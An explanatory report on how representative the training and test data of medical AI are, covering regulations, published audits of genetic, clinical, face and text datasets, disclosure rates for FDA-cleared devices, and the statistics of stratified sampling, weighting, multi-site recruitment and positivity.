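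Chinese technical guidelines from March 2022 require makers of AI medical devices to show that their training data are representative (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research*).

### Voluntary standards

STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets, published in late 2024 after consultation with more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under the recommendations, dataset compilers should record which groups are in the data, which are missing and how people were assigned to groups, and model developers should name in advance the groups at risk of harm and test the model on each.

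ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series on data quality for machine learning. Its second part, published in 2024, gives formulas for measuring data quality and treats representativeness, balance and diversity as separate properties. This improves on most laws, which use one word for all three. But the standard sets no minimum scores, so organisations that adopt it choose their own targets.

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Proportions | Coverage | Results by subgroup |
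|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Arguably | Data must suit the setting of use | In the instructions, "when appropriate" |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Advisory; still a draft in February 2026 | Explain how data represent patients | Explain how data represent conditions of use | Yes |
| US health-records rule | Binding for certification; repeal proposed | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose measures of fairness |
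| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Disclose | Identify missing groups | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Measure | Measure | No |

*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of clinical AI models, recommends that funders and policymakers require "minimum thresholds for representativeness" before they fund an AI study. A threshold would be easy to check and hard to evade. But each use would need a fixed comparison population, since the same dataset can meet the threshold when compared with the census and miss it when compared with a count of patients. If the rule also set a maximum, it could penalise a developer who deliberately collected extra records from a small group.

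### Genetic studies and health records

The widest gaps on record are in genetics. The count by Wang and colleagues of participants in genome-wide association studies to April 2025 gives these ratios against the world's population:

| Ancestry | Share of participants | Share of world population | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 87.0% | 9.0% | 9.7 |
| East Asian | 5.1% | 20.0% | 0.26 |
| African | 1.1% | 15.5% | 0.07 |
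| South Asian and other Asian | 0.4% | 33.8% | 0.01 |

The South Asian ratio is about a sixth of the African ratio, which gets most of the attention. Relative to population, the studies include roughly 800 people of European ancestry for each person of South Asian ancestry. The imbalance does not seem to be shrinking. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the European share, 81 percent in 2016 and 86 percent in 2021, although differences in counting may account for some of the rise.

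These figures count participations, not people. The total is 1.83 billion, more than a fifth of humanity, because each new study that uses a large, popular database counts the people in it again. Wang and colleagues removed repeats within a publication as far as they could, but not repeats across publications. The ratios therefore describe the evidence geneticists have used. If most of the heavily reused databases are European, as UK Biobank is, counting each person once would probably show a smaller gap between Europeans and other groups.

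Wang and colleagues also examined research based on electronic health records, a common source of training data for medical AI. They found 37,729 publications from 2014 to 2024 tagged with a region. In 2024, Africa had 2.5 percent of the studies and 18.6 percent of the world's population, a ratio of 0.13. The ratio was 0.07 for South Asia and 0.29 for China. The United States had 39.7 percent of the studies. Counting papers is a crude measure, because a study of 500 patients counts as much as a study of five million. Poorer countries' late adoption of electronic records also explains part of the shortage, and changing the sampling method cannot supply the missing records.

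The world's population is the right comparison for a claim about human genetics or about medicine in general. A hospital in Lyon that wants a model for its own patients would learn little from that comparison.

### Clinical decision instruments

Doctors often use scores and checklists to estimate, for example, whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the patients used to develop all 690 such instruments on MDCalc, a popular medical website, with the 2020 US population. Many of the instruments are simple by AI standards, with a median of five inputs, but their developers fitted them to patient data and they can fail in the same ways as AI systems. The median sample was 853 patients and the smallest was five.

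Participants were 73 percent White and 55 percent male. Obra and colleagues report that White participants were significantly over-represented, Latino participants significantly under-represented, and men over-represented with a p-value below 0.00001. Men were about 49 percent of Americans in the 2020 census, so their PPR is about 1.12 and women's about 0.88, both within the usual band. The p-value is very low despite this fairly small gap because the test drew on hundreds of instruments.

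Whether White participants count as over-represented depends on which census figure is used. People who gave White as their only race were 61.6 percent of the population, which makes the PPR 1.19, just inside the band. Excluding those who are also Hispanic lowers the share to 57.8 percent and raises the PPR to 1.26, above the band. The second comparison seems fairer here because Obra and colleagues treat Latino as a separate category, but it is uncomfortable that the result depends on this choice.

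An average also hides the worst cases. Of the 374 instruments with usable data on sex, 242 had more men than women, and 25 had patients of only one sex. Most of those 25 were for conditions such as ovarian cancer, where a single-sex sample is appropriate, but some were not, including a widely used scale for depression.

Obra and colleagues admit that the US population is a makeshift comparison, since different instruments suit different patients and few come with a description of their intended patients. In one of their examples, the developers of the Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome enrolled more women than men, in line with the disease's prevalence in Western countries. In Asia, the disease is about equally common in both sexes, so the same data could be close to proportional balance in Germany but far from it in Singapore.

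They also found that for 177 of the instruments, researchers had to follow patients after enrolment to learn the outcome. Patients without a phone, transport or a stable address are harder to follow. The team behind the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after an injury, left out patients they could not reach. A PPR calculated at enrolment would not reflect that loss.

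Obra and colleagues call all this "potential" bias because they had no data on whether the instruments work worse for underrepresented groups.

### A collection that tracks itself

Outsiders conduct most audits, years after the data were collected. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, an American collection of images for COVID-19 research, instead checks its own demographics each time a new batch arrives. Whitney and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to track those demographics over its first year, up to August 2022.

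The match on age stayed steady. On sex, the whole collection matched the census more closely than its COVID-19 patients matched the national case count, and the difference widened slightly as the proportion of men rose. On race, the two comparisons ended up about equally close. The collection had a substantially higher proportion of Black patients than either the census or the case count, which a single distance measure cannot show.

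Only six sites had supplied images by then, so one large new contributor could shift every figure. This is a good reason to check continually, because a team that spots a drift early can still look for different hospitals. But the checks covered only age, sex, race and ethnicity. Whitney and colleagues list factors the checks omitted, including income, education, whether patients lived in urban or rural areas, and whether the hospital was a university or community one.

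### Faces and languages

The best-known audit outside medicine is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took two sets of face images that researchers used as benchmarks and classified each person's skin on a six-point scale from dermatology. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of those in IJB-A, which came from a US government programme, and 86.2 percent of those in Adience, a collection of photographs from the web.

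Women were 24.6 percent of the people in IJB-A, a PPR of about 0.5 against a world population that is half female. In Adience they were 52.0 percent, a PPR of about 1.04. An auditor who checked Adience for sex alone would have passed it, even though women with darker skin were only 7.4 percent of the people in it. In IJB-A they were 4.4 percent.

Nobody can calculate a proper PPR for skin type, because no census records it. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, aiming to represent lighter and darker skin and both sexes well rather than to match the world's population. They used the photographs to test three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. The programs' highest error rates were 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Those programs are long out of date,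 but the older benchmarks had too few darker-skinned women to make such a failure obvious.

Text is harder to audit. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93 percent of the words in the training data for GPT-3, an early large language model, were English. Roughly one person in six speaks English, so the ratio is between five and six. But this ratio compares a share of words with a share of people. Much English text comes from people with another first language, and a word count doesn't show the writers' age, sex or country. The ratio is lower if the target population is the model's users rather than everyone alive.

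### How many developers disclose who is in their data?

Fewer than 30 percent of authorised AI medical devices are said to disclose the demographics of their training data. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes this figure to "a recent decade-long review" by Zhang and colleagues, who did not measure it. They state it in their introduction and cite a white paper on discrimination in machine learning (World Economic Forum, 2018), which was published in March 2018 and so cannot have counted devices authorised up to 2025. The figure does not appear to come from any primary review of devices, which is a reason to stop using it.

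Researchers who did count found much less disclosure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Only 31 summaries (4.5 percent) gave the demographics of the people studied. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers 692 devices from nearly the same period, 153 of which (22.1 percent) had reported demographics.

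The two counts conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues sort all 31 of their devices by the proportion of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so they evidently counted only summaries that reported race or ethnicity. Muralidharan and colleagues counted summaries with any demographic detail, most commonly age. They found race or ethnicity for 25 devices, or 3.6 percent. They give 14.5 percent in their discussion, but that does not match their results. So about one summary in 25 reported race or ethnicity, and about one in five reported at least one demographic detail.

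Both teams counted descriptions of the people on whom manufacturers tested the devices. Neither count covers the people in the training data. Academic papers describe their patients more often than device summaries do, at least in eye medicine. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covered papers in highly cited journals from 2020 to 2023 and found that 58.6 percent reported sex or gender and 35.8 percent reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

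Disclosure has improved. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5 percent had summaries that reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Reporting of results by subgroup has also increased. Lin and colleagues found some assessment of bias for 2.5 percent of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3 percent of those cleared since. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports a total of 1,430 devices by December 2025. More than half of those came after the two audits of summaries ended, so the older counts are becoming less relevant.

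Public summaries may understate what regulators know, since manufacturers can give the FDA details that are never published. Those details don't help a hospital that has only the public summary when deciding what to buy. A study of devices for dementia, reported by the HMP Global Learning Network, searched FDA summaries and journal articles for information on the data used to validate the devices. Eight articles gave patients' ages and seven gave their sex. None of the articles gave race or ethnicity, though one FDA summary did.

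*Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025), from the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, argues that training data deserve more of this scrutiny because a tool is unlikely to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in them. Examining a dataset can also help show which tools most need testing, and on whom. The study accepts that good training data do not guarantee a good tool. On this view, disclosure is most useful as a warning, and it works only if developers publish the figures before hospitals buy the product.

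### When no ratio is possible

A PPR divides a group's share of the dataset by its share of the target population, and either share can be missing. For most FDA-cleared devices, the racial makeup of the dataset is not public. For face datasets, there are no population figures on skin type. Population figures on ethnicity are also missing in countries such as France, where the census does not collect them.

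More often the records exist but have blanks. In the national COVID-19 case records that Whitney and colleagues used, race was missing for over 30 percent of cases, and it was missing for about 10 percent of patients in the imaging collection. The damage is easy to work out. If a fraction m of records are blank and a group has a share s of the rest, its true share lies between

(1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m

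The lower limit is the group's share if none of the blank records belong to it, and the upper limit is its share if all of them do. Suppose Black patients are 15 percent of the cases with a recorded race, and 30 percent of records are blank. Their true share of cases is then between 10.5 and 40.5 percent. If they are 20 percent of the patients with a recorded race in a dataset where 10 percent of records are blank, their share of the dataset is between 18 and 28 percent. The PPR could then be from 0.44 to 2.7.

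An analyst who drops the blanks gets 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 and may report it without comment. That ratio is right if the people with blank records have the same racial mix as everyone else, but they may not, because blanks tend to be concentrated in particular hospitals and regions. Wang and colleagues dropped entries with no reported ancestry from their genetic count, so their ratios depend on the same assumption, though the gaps they found are so large that a modest number of blanks could hardly close them.

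Privacy law can make these gaps hard to fill. European law restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin and health, which auditors need. The AI Act as passed in 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not suffice. Mirugwe, who wants disclosure to become universal, concedes that some privacy techniques make it harder. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains the model on its own patients and sends back only model updates, so the developer never sees the records. Each hospital would have to count its own patients, using the same categories as the others, before anyone could add up the totals.

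## How does stratified sampling work, and when should groups be sampled unequally?

With stratified sampling, developers can set each group's share of a dataset in advance instead of checking it afterwards. They divide the target population into groups called strata, such as women under 65 and women aged 65 and over, so that each person belongs to exactly one. They then decide how many people to sample from each stratum, known as the allocation, and select them at random. If the allocation doesn't match the population's proportions, they use weights to correct for this when calculating a result for the whole population.

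Random selection within a stratum requires a list of its members, such as a hospital's patient register. Researchers without a list often set a quota for each group and take whoever comes first. A quota sample can match the proportions of a stratified sample, but its members may be unusual for their group, for instance because frequent hospital visitors are easiest to recruit.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model makes mistakes across a whole population. Let qᵢ be stratum i's share of the population and eᵢ the model's error rate on the records from that stratum. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is:

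e = Σ qᵢeᵢ

Zuev (2013), in *Math408 Lecture 19*, shows that an estimate of this type is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples. If the sample is a small fraction of each stratum, its variance is approximately:

Var(e) = Σ qᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of records from stratum i and σᵢ is the standard deviation within it, which for an error rate is √(eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)). The square root of the variance is the standard error. Differences between strata don't add to the variance, because the allocation fixes how many records come from each. A stratified sample with the population's proportions is therefore more precise than a simple random sample of the same size, as *Chapter 3 Stratification* explains, unless all the strata have the same average, in which case the two are equally precise.

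### Dividing the records among the groups

Under proportional allocation, each stratum has the same share of the sample as of the population. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so the records need no weights. Under equal allocation, every stratum supplies the same number of records. Neyman allocation, the subject of a lecture by Zuev (2013), *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, gives the overall estimate the lowest possible variance for a fixed total of n records. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

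nᵢ = n × qᵢσᵢ / Σ qⱼσⱼ

Suppose a population consists of a large group (90 percent) and a small group (10 percent). A developer draws 1,000 cases, and the model errs on 10 percent of the cases in each group. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 in both groups, so Neyman allocation is the same as proportional allocation. The table also includes a compromise that Hadfield and Konya propose for planning surveys, which makes each group's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its share of the population.

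| Allocation | Cases (large, small) | 95% margin, large group | 95% margin, small group | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900, 100 | ±2.0 points | ±5.9 points | 0.95 points |
| Square-root | 750, 250 | ±2.1 points | ±3.7 points | 1.00 points |
| Equal | 500, 500 | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points | 1.21 points |

Equal allocation cuts the small group's margin of error by more than half but makes the overall rate less precise. Square-root allocation achieves much of the improvement for the small group while making the overall rate only slightly less precise.

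Equal allocation is also the best of the three for comparing the groups. The standard error of the difference between their error rates is 3.2 points under proportional allocation and 1.9 points under equal allocation. A developer would probably miss a real five-point gap with the proportional sample, but would probably detect it with the equal sample.

Neyman allocation takes more cases than proportional allocation from groups whose outcomes vary more. If the model were wrong about 5 percent of the large group and 30 percent of the small group, the small group's standard deviation would be about twice as high, and Neyman allocation would take 189 cases from it instead of 100. This would reduce the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77 points. The small group's margin of error would still be ±6.5 points, because Neyman allocation is designed only to make the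 overall estimate precise. It also requires the developer to know the standard deviations in advance, and the best allocation for one outcome can be poor for another.

*Chapter 3 Stratification* also covers the case where the budget is fixed and records from some groups cost more than others. The best sample size for each group is then proportional to qᵢσᵢ/√cᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of one record from that group. If a group's records cost four times as much, its sample size relative to the other groups is halved.

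Unequal sampling makes sense when the goal is a reliable result for a small group or a comparison between groups. For an error rate near 10 percent, a margin of ±3 points requires about 384 cases from the group, whether it makes up 10 percent of the population or 1 percent. The teaching notes *Stratified Sampling* warn that choosing sample sizes to reach a target margin within each stratum makes the overall estimate less precise than other allocations would. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), who are FDA scientists, accept in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that sampling some patient subgroups more heavily may be efficient, but they want test data in particular to match the target population.

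### Weighting the records back to the population

After unequal sampling, a plain average of the records is usually a biased estimate of the population average, so each record needs a weight. An inverse-probability weight is one divided by the person's chance of selection. If the population in the example has 100,000 people, equal allocation samples 500 of the 90,000 people in the large group, so each sampled person represents 180 people and gets a weight of 180. It also samples 500 of the 10,000 people in the small group, so each of them gets a weight of 20. Developers can also use these weights in training, so that mistakes on records with higher weights count for more.

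If nobody designed the sample, the chances of selection are unknown. Analysts can instead weight each stratum by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is called cell weighting or poststratification. This weight is the inverse of the stratum's PPR, so a stratum with a PPR of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.

Cell weighting needs the population's joint proportions, whereas raking needs only the marginal ones. Suppose a sample of 100 people contains 10 young women, 20 older women, 40 young men and 30 older men, and the population is 50 percent women and 40 percent young. The analyst first multiplies the women's weights by 50/30 and the men's by 50/70. The sexes now match the population, but young people have 45 percent of the weight. Adjusting the weights by age corrects this but raises women's share to 51 percent. After a few more rounds, both characteristics match. But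 raking preserves the association between age and sex in the sample, where few of the young people are women. Young women end up with 14 percent of the weight, even if they are 20 percent of the population.

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The sums run over all the records. In the example, equal allocation gives 500 records a weight of 1.8 and 500 a weight of 0.2, after rescaling the weights to average 1. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,640, or about 610, so the 1,000 weighted records estimate the overall rate only as precisely as 610 unweighted ones would. The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, here 1.64. When all members of a group have the same weight, the design effect is Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ, where qᵢ is the group's share of the population and pᵢ is its share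 of the sample.

*balance* (2023), a paper on weighting software, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. This assumption holds when both groups have the same error rate. With error rates of 5 and 30 percent, Kish's formula implies a standard error of 1.07 percentage points under equal allocation, but the stratified formula gives 0.90.

The loss becomes severe when a group is very scarce. If the small group supplied only ten of the 1,000 cases, the effective sample size would be about 550. If it supplied only one, that person would carry a tenth of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 93. In the genetic studies that Wang and colleagues counted, weighting participants to match the world's population would give a design effect of around 30. Nearly all of that would come from the shortage of South Asian participants rather than the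 huge surplus of Europeans.

Hadfield and Konya calculated the loss for the Global Dialogues surveys. Each round had about 1,075 respondents, but an effective sample size of only 189 when they weighted by country, gender and age. The average design effect of 3.04 accounts for a drop to about 350, and the rest of the loss comes from respondents who did not fit any category in the population figures. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence gave a design effect of 11.41, because online surveys reach so few rural people. Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit such losses, but this restores some of the original imbalance.

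### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for a stratum with no one in the sample, so analysts have to merge it with a similar stratum or use a model to predict its results. In both cases, they assume that the missing people resemble the people sampled.

Weighting also fails when the people who enter the data differ from the rest of their stratum in ways that nobody recorded. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined the Facebook survey that was wrong by 17 percentage points. Its weights left out education and race, but a Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people included both in its weights and still overestimated uptake by 14 points in May 2021. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the accurate online panel of about 1,000 people by age and gender alone, to approximate the Facebook method.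 The panel's estimate for March was then 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high, so most of the difference came from how the surveys recruited people.

They use a formula that shows why a large sample does not help:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. ρ is the correlation across the population between a person's outcome and whether that person is in the sample. With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. If σ is close to 0.5, a correlation of only 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey produces an error of about 16 points. Under Kish's formula, which ignores this bias, the Facebook survey's effective sample size would be roughly 170,000 a week. When Bradley and colleagues allowed for bias, they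 found an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation in which weighting election polls by region, sex and age barely reduced their systematic bias.

Medical datasets can also lose particular kinds of patients within a stratum. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (Zare, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) reports why patients with inherited metabolic diseases did not join a study at Heidelberg University Hospital. Staff approached 234 patients, and 113 consented. Among the other 121, the most common reason was a missing signature (30 percent), because German law requires both parents to consent for a child. Language barriers accounted for 20 percent and outright refusal for 5 percent. A child whose parents spoke little German was presumably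 less likely to enter the data than another child of the same age and sex with the same disease, and weights based on those three traits cannot correct for that difference.

### How strata multiply

Analysts can reduce hidden selection by recording more characteristics and dividing the population more finely, but the number of strata grows quickly. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (Borza, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides American adults by two genders, three age bands, five racial categories and two ethnic categories, which makes 60 strata. Adding four types of hospital and five makes of scanner would make 1,200, and twenty yes-or-no characteristics alone would make more than a million.

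A simple random sample of n records has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of missing a stratum that makes up a share q of the population. If a stratum is 0.1 percent of the population, about 37 percent of samples of 1,000 records will miss it. A developer needs about 3,000 records for a 95 percent chance of including at least one person from that stratum, and 100,000 records to include 100 people on average.

In the 60-stratum division, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults account for 12 strata but only 0.24 percent of the adult population. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include two or three of them, so at least nine of the 12 strata would be empty. Stratified sampling can deliberately fill these strata, but only if the developer can find people who belong to them.

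### Recruiting from several sites

Developers of medical AI can seldom select individual patients from a national list. They usually choose hospitals, each of which supplies whatever mix of patients it has and can persuade to take part. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets*, designed an algorithm that divides recruitment among sites while learning about their patients:

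1. Give each site a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible mix of groups is. It has one number per group, which works like a count of the people seen so far. With no prior information, every number starts at 0.5.
2. Draw one plausible mix at random from each site's distribution.
3. Treating those mixes as correct, find the division of the next batch among the sites that would bring the whole dataset closest to the target population.
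4. Recruit the batch.
5. Add the new participants to the dataset and to their sites' counts, then return to step 2.

If a site's first ten recruits are eight women and two men, its numbers rise from 0.5 and 0.5 to 8.5 and 2.5, and its expected share of women becomes 77 percent. The draws vary widely for a site with few recruits, so the algorithm tries different sites early on. They vary less as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler learning which slot machines pay best while playing them.

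Borza and colleagues simulated the recruitment of 10,000 people from nine American health systems in 20 quarterly batches. They measured the mismatch with the US population by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is 0 for a perfect match. The algorithm finished at 0.1257 with no prior knowledge of the sites and at 0.1157 with full knowledge. After five batches, even the uninformed version matched the population better than simple rules such as an equal split. But the patients at one site, Wake Forest, had a divergence of 0.1199, so a developer who happened to recruit only there would have got a closer match than the uninformed version. The informed version recruited mostly from the Mayo Clinic, which had too few Black patients for a national sample, and from Duke and the University of North Carolina, which had too many.

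A combined dataset is an average of the sites' mixes, so no algorithm can raise a group's share above its share at the site where it is highest. In this study, Asian people made up 6.5 percent of the US population but no more than about 2.6 percent of the patients at any of the nine sites. The method also depends on the sites staying fairly stable. In simulations where recruiting at a site changed how willing its larger groups were to join, the algorithm lost its advantage over simple rules once this effect exceeded roughly 5 to 25 percent per batch.

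Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, tested a similar algorithm on existing records of law students, borrowers, intensive-care patients and Texas employees. They compared choosing one site per round with dividing each round among several sites. Dividing rounds worked best and often came close to a rule given full information about the sites, although all the methods performed similarly when the sites did not change. They also found that more representative data rarely made the models fairer.

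### The All of Us simulation

All of Us is an American research programme that collects health records and genetic data from volunteers and deliberately recruits many people from groups that medical research has neglected. The NIH, which runs the programme, reported in June that scientists could use data from more than 747,000 participants (NIH, 2026). Borza and colleagues (2025) asked whether the programme could have done better by dividing its recruitment differently among the same hospitals. They studied 269,862 people who joined through 50 sites between 2017 and 2022.

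Black participants made up 23.8 percent of this dataset and 13.2 percent of the census population, a PPR of 1.8. Asian participants made up 3.8 percent of the dataset and 6.5 percent of the population, a PPR of 0.58. The study used two measures for the 60 strata together, and lower values are better on both. Representation is the dataset's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the census proportions, and coverage is its divergence from an equal split across the strata.

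The coverage measure is only a rough guide to whether any group is missing. A dataset with 59 equal strata and one empty stratum would have a divergence of ln(60/59), or 0.017, which is far better than the real dataset's 1.045.

Borza and colleagues simulated the recruitment 40 times, with their algorithm starting with no information about the sites. Each quarter, it recruited as many people as All of Us really had, but could divide them differently among the sites, aiming for a chosen balance between the two measures.

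| Measure | Actual dataset | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from census proportions | 0.1834 | 0.1508 |
| Divergence from equal balance | 1.0450 | 0.9557 |
| Strata with a share between their census share and a sixtieth | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Participants from racial or ethnic minorities | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| Participants from groups under-represented in research, by age, race or ethnicity | 69.4% | 68.2% |

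The divergences fell by about 18 and 9 percent. The algorithm's target for the first measure was 0.04, which it missed by a wide margin, largely because of who was available at the 50 sites. The figure in the last row of the table moved slightly away from the programme's goal of 75 percent.

Small differences between sites affected where the algorithm recruited. Two sites in Boston had broadly similar participants, but the algorithm recruited more at the one with a higher proportion of Black participants and less at the other. Of three sites in New York, only one had any Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander participants, and only one other had at least the census proportion of Asian participants.

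The real gains would probably be smaller. Some sites would have had to recruit about ten times as many people as they did, and the simulation assumed that their mix of volunteers would stay the same. The data also did not include American Indian and Alaska Native participants, so the study could not show how the new division would affect them.

The simulation also assumed that recruiting a participant costs the same at every site. Zare and colleagues built a model to plan how many of 1,900 patients to recruit at each of 24 European centres and which laboratories should analyse their samples, given the centres' capacity and the laboratories' prices. The model cut laboratory costs by about 30 percent compared with a simpler rule when laboratory capacity was unlimited, but it was not designed to match the patients' demographics to any population.

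## Why can data with the right proportions still fail to cover the population?

Suppose a population is one quarter young women, one quarter older women, one quarter young men and one quarter older men. One developer combines records from a maternity clinic and a veterans' hospital into dataset A, which is half young women and half older men. Another developer builds dataset B from the records of a general hospital that sees a lot of young women.

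| | Population | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| Older women | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Young men | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Older men | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| PPR for women, and for young people | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| PPR for men, and for older people | – | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Dataset A has a perfect PPR for each sex and each age group but omits half the population. Dataset B is outside the 0.8 to 1.2 band on every ratio, but it includes people from all four groups.

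Weighting can repair dataset B. Each young woman's record gets a weight of 0.25/0.55, or 0.45, and every other record gets 0.25/0.15, or 1.67. The weighted data then match the population on every combination of age and sex, but the effective sample size falls to about 73 percent of the actual one. Weighting cannot repair dataset A. Raking leaves every weight at 1 because the marginal proportions already match, and cell weighting would require dividing 0.25 by zero.

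Dataset A contains only young women and older men. Suppose that 10 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men have a disease. The risk may rise with age, in which case about 30 percent of older women have it too. Or men may be at higher risk than women of the same age, in which case the figure for older women could be 10 percent. The data fit both explanations equally well, and a million more records from the same two sources would not help distinguish them.

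The overall average is easier to get right. If age and sex each add a fixed amount to the risk, the two missing groups have the same average risk as the two groups in the data, so the plain average of dataset A, 20 percent, is correct for the whole population. Matching the marginal proportions guarantees this for any additive outcome. But the average can be wrong if age and sex interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. If 50 percent of older women and 10 percent of young men had the disease, the true average would be 25 percent.

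### Support, positivity and overlap

A population's support is the set of covariate combinations that can occur in it. In the example, the population's support contains four combinations of age and sex, and dataset A's support contains two.

Positivity is the condition that everyone in the target population had some chance of entering the dataset. If S = 1 marks a record in the dataset and X stands for its covariates, the condition is:

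P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every combination x that occurs in the target population

For prediction models, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) require in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* that any combination of inputs that can occur among the people the model will be used on also be possible in the population that supplied its training data.

A combination of characteristics can be missing from a dataset for structural reasons or by chance. A maternity clinic has no male patients, so collecting more of its records will never add any. A hospital that treats everyone may have no record of an 85-year-old man with a rare disease because none has come in yet. More records from the same hospital will eventually fill that gap, but developers need another source of data to fill a structural one. The two kinds of gap look the same in the data, so developers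 have to know how the records were collected to tell them apart.

Some combinations of characteristics could enter the dataset but rarely do. Statisticians call this a practical violation of positivity. The data overlap less with the target population as combinations that are common in that population become scarcer in the data.

### The critique of ratios

In *Who Are We Missing?*, Parikh, Ross and colleagues (2025) study how to apply the result of a randomised trial to a wider population. They object that researchers usually compare a trial with its target population one covariate at a time, which can miss gaps like those in dataset A. These comparisons also treat every covariate as equally important, even though many have no bearing on the result. Wang and colleagues, including Parikh, make both objections to the PPR. They say it can exaggerate the importance of imbalances that do not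 affect the conclusion and miss people for whom the data are too sparse for a reliable estimate.

The objection about irrelevant traits follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose women are 30 percent of a trial and 50 percent of patients, a PPR of 0.6. If a drug works equally well in both sexes, the trial's average effect is still right for the patients. If the drug lowers the risk of relapse by 20 points in women and 10 in men, the trial will show an average reduction of 13 points, but the average for patients is 15. The error is the difference in women's share (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in effect (10 points). Only characteristics that change the drug's effect, which statisticians call effect modifiers, can cause this kind of error.

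Checking many irrelevant characteristics also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 independent traits at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look unbalanced even when the sample is random.

Parikh and colleagues also make the argument in terms of precision. They derive the variance of a weighted estimate of the average effect in the target population. Leaving out a constant, each trial participant with covariates x adds an amount that includes:

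(τ(x) − τ)² / π(x)

Here τ(x) is the treatment effect in people with covariates x, τ is the average effect in the target population, and π(x) is the selection score, the estimated probability that such a person is in the trial rather than only in the target population. A participant from a rare group adds nothing to this term if the group's treatment effect equals τ, and a great deal if it is far from τ.

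This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a group with a low selection score also has few participants, and the two effects cancel out when the term is averaged over the whole trial. Another part of the formula does grow as a group becomes scarcer. It reflects the ordinary variation in outcomes among people with the same covariates, and it grows even if the treatment works equally well for everyone. An imbalance in an irrelevant trait therefore reduces precision if the analyst includes that trait in the weights. The analyst can avoid this loss by leaving the trait out, but has to know that it is irrelevant.

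Parikh and colleagues used an algorithm called ROOT to search for groups that were poorly covered in START, a trial that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction in 1,271 people. Their target population was 740,015 people who entered publicly funded treatment in the United States from 2015 to 2017. They found two such groups: Black people who had used amphetamines but not cannabis, and Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Separate PPRs for race, sex and each drug would not have identified either group.

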